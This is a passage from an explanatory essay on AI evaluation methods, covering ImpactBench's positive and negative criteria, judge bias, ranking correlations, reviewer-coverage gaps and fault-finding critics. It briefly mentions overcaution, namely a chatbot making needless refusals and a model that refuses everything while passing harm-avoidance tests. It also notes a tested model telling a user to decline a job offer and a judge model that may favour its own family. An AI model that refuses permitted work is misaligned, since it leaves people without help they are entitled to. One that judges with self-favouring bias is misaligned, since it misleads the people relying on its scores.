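Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, kept positive and negative criteria separate, so their results can be compared. They tested ten models on 460 desirable behaviors, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 undesirable ones, such as making value judgments for them. For each behavior, a language model played a user in six conversations with every tested model, each up to six turns long, and tried to provoke a failure. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the behavior had occurred. The tested model passed a positive criterion if the desirable behavior occurred and a negative criterion if the undesirable behavior did not.

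Across 48,540 conversations, the models passed 68.7% of the tests on positive criteria and 53.1% of those on negative criteria. The combined pass rate was about 62%, but a different mix of criteria could have moved it several points in either direction.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that models' higher pass rates on the positive tests don't show that avoiding harm is inherently harder than doing good, because the two sets of criteria test different behaviors. The length of the conversations may also contribute to the gap. If a conversation has six replies, each with the same independent chance of showing a behavior, and a single appearance settles the verdict, then a model that behaved badly in 10% of its replies would pass 53.1% of the negative tests. A model that behaved well in only 17.6% of its replies would pass 68.7% of the positive ones. The real judge had more detailed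 rules for mixed evidence, but one reply could still be decisive. In one failed conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra gave balanced advice about a job offer, told the user to turn the offer down after being pressed, and then went back to discussing the trade-offs.

The judge could also have widened the gap. The team didn't tell it which behaviors were desirable, a sensible precaution against a bias toward harsh verdicts. But a bias toward marking behaviors as present would still raise the positive pass rate and lower the negative one. If the judge marked them as present 7.8 percentage points too often on both sets, the correct pass rates would both be 60.9%, with no gap. The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases compared, so an error of that size is possible.

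The models' order changed much less than their pass rates:

| Model | Positive criteria | Negative criteria | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 11.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 17.3 |
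| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 24.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 29.4 |

The correlation between the two rankings is 0.94, where 1 means identical order, and 41 of the 45 pairs of models are in the same order on both.

A criterion that every model fails lowers the scores but can't change the order. ImpactBench has seven negative criteria about intruding on users' planning that no model passed in any conversation. The team thinks this part of the rubric and the judge's verdicts on it need checking. Dropping the seven criteria would raise the models' negative pass rates by 0.6 to 1.4 points without changing their ranking.

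Most of the other criteria didn't affect all models equally, since the drop ranged from 6.2 to 29.4 points. But models with lower positive scores generally had larger drops, so the negative criteria mostly widened the gaps between models without reordering them. An exception was Claude Opus 5, which was 1.0 point ahead of Grok 4.6 on positive criteria but dropped 5.5 points more, so it finished 4.5 points behind.

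The high correlation also depends on comparing strong models with much weaker ones. Among the five models with the highest positive scores, it falls to 0.70, so the choice of criteria may matter more between close competitors than the overall figure suggests. The shared judge may also have raised the correlation. GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the ten models judged, and it came second on both lists, behind another GPT-5.6 model. If the judge gave higher scores to the style of its own family, that would have pushed both rankings in the same direction.

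None of the ten models seems to have given up as much usefulness for safety as the chatbot with 40 needless refusals in the made-up comparison. Adding a model that refused everything would lower the correlation, because that model would pass nearly all the negative criteria and fail nearly all the positive ones.

The models' ranking can also depend on the subject of the criteria. On positive criteria about finance, the ranking was roughly the reverse of the ranking on everything else, with a correlation of −0.57. But each model had only 54 conversations about finance. Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.2 each passed 34 of them and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 29, a difference that could easily be chance.

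### Criteria taken from human reviews

Designers often base their criteria on what experts have said about similar work, so a good point that the experts missed may earn no credit. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI systems that review scientific papers. Researchers often score these systems by how closely their comments match those of human reviewers. The team collected human reviews of 3,900 papers submitted to two machine learning conferences and sorted the comments into 23 subcategories, such as experimental design, writing and plagiarism. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.10 subcategories, and all the reviewers of a paper together covered 9.23.

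Not all of the remaining 13.77 are oversights. Reviewers raised plagiarism for about 1% of papers, presumably because they saw no sign of it in the others. The few who mentioned it gave overall scores 1.47 points lower on average than the rest. Because of this reporting asymmetry, not mentioning plagiarism is usually a good sign. For 17% of papers, no reviewer mentioned significance, and this omission is harder to interpret because reviewers are supposed to assess it.

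To test whether these gaps affect scores, the team split reviews by four AI models into comments in subcategories the human reviewers had covered and comments in other subcategories. A language model scored both parts against the human reviews on five 1-to-5 scales. Comments in the other subcategories scored 0.23 points lower on average.

Deng and colleagues conclude that valid comments can lose points because the human reviewers didn't cover the same subject. The test doesn't fully establish this, because nobody checked whether the lower-scoring comments were valid. The largest drops were in thoroughness (0.35) and correctness (0.27), which the judge scored by comparison with the human reviews, so the lack of a matching human comment probably explains part of the penalty. But clarity also fell by 0.15, and it shouldn't depend on what the human reviewers wrote. Either those comments were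 a little worse, or the judge's low scores for their content also lowered its scores for clarity. A similar effect seems to have occurred among the crowdworkers who reported extra errors in misplaced answers.

The team scores an AI review only in subcategories where a human also commented, and separately reports how many subcategories the review covers. This removes the unfair penalty but leaves the other comments unchecked, so a model could increase its coverage by adding baseless comments on subjects the human reviewers had ignored. Every model did occasionally comment on a paper's figures even though it had received only the text, but this happened fewer than 0.05 times per paper.

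### Whether automated judges report too many faults

Human reviewers leave things out, but a language model asked to find faults may report some that don't exist. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of issues that model judges reported in role-play dialogues with the number present. When the judges assessed one aspect of quality at a time, they reported one or two issues in dialogues that had none. When they assessed all aspects together, they reported no more than about 15 issues, even in dialogues that had 20. The judges therefore reported too many or too few issues depending on whether they assessed the aspects separately or together, and on how many issues the dialogue had.

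Reporting at least one or two issues every time does the most harm when the systems being judged are good. If a judge reports one issue for a dialogue that has one and also for a dialogue that has none, the better dialogue gets no credit for being better. A developer may also waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The study used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

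Model judges, like people, can overlook what a rubric leaves out. Li and colleagues altered pieces of creative writing to exploit gaps in the scoring criteria, then counted how often the score rose by at least half a point. Depending on the judge, this happened 8 to 12 percentage points more often than with unaltered pieces.

In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025) had three GPT models judge 762 image descriptions written by another AI system, and they report a "consistent 2:1 bias" towards negative assessment. Each judge used human descriptions of the images to write two types of question. Positive questions checked whether the AI description included a correct detail, and negative questions checked whether it avoided an incorrect one.

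The scoring rules treat omissions differently on the two types of question. On a positive question, a correct detail earns 1 point, an omission earns 0 and a mistake loses half a point. On a negative question, avoiding the incorrect detail earns 1 point and including it loses 1. A description that mentions half of the details in the positive questions and makes no mistakes would average 0.5 on the positive questions and 1 on the negative ones, so its negative score would be twice its positive score even with an unbiased judge.

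A difference in scores between the two types of question therefore can't separate a judge's bias from the difficulty of the questions, because describing an image fully is harder than avoiding a particular mistake. A high score on negative questions also means that the judge found few errors, which is hardly evidence of a bias toward finding them. If the ratio instead describes the questions that the models wrote, it shows what those questions check, not how much evidence the models needed before reporting a fault. A better test would measure each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate on descriptions with known errors.

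The same rules show why negative criteria need positive ones beside them. A blank description would score 0 on the positive questions and 1 on the negative ones. Because Abdoli and colleagues weight both types equally, it would earn half marks on this part of the evaluation.

### People working with a critic

OpenAI had earlier studied what happens when people use a model's complaints in their own work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), its researchers trained a version of GPT-4, now long out of date, to critique code. Contractors had inserted bugs into some of the programs, so the researchers knew about at least some of the faults. The critic caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also complained more often about bugs that did not exist or were too trivial to matter.

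When the researchers adjusted the critic to write longer lists of problems, it caught more real bugs but also made more false or trivial complaints, much like an annotator with a looser decision threshold. People who wrote critiques with the critic's help caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer, apparently because they rejected some of its bad suggestions and kept most of the good ones. Everyone in the study was looking for problems, so it can't show how asking them for merits would have changed their judgments.

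### Problems-only and balanced forms

None of these studies randomly assigned people to rate the same AI outputs on either a problems-only form or a balanced one, although such an experiment may exist elsewhere. Hosking and colleagues came fairly close. They had one group flag faults and another give overall scores, but neither group answered specific questions about merits. ImpactBench has both positive and negative criteria, but they describe different behaviors, and a language model applied them.

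The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose the balanced form lowers the flag rate from 25% to 20%. With about 1,100 ratings on each form, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the ratings are independent, which they won't be in practice. To detect a five-point change in the gap between two systems, researchers would need about 2,200 ratings of each system on each form. One system should be cautious and the other more forthcoming, since two systems with similar strengths and weaknesses would probably rank in the same order on either form.
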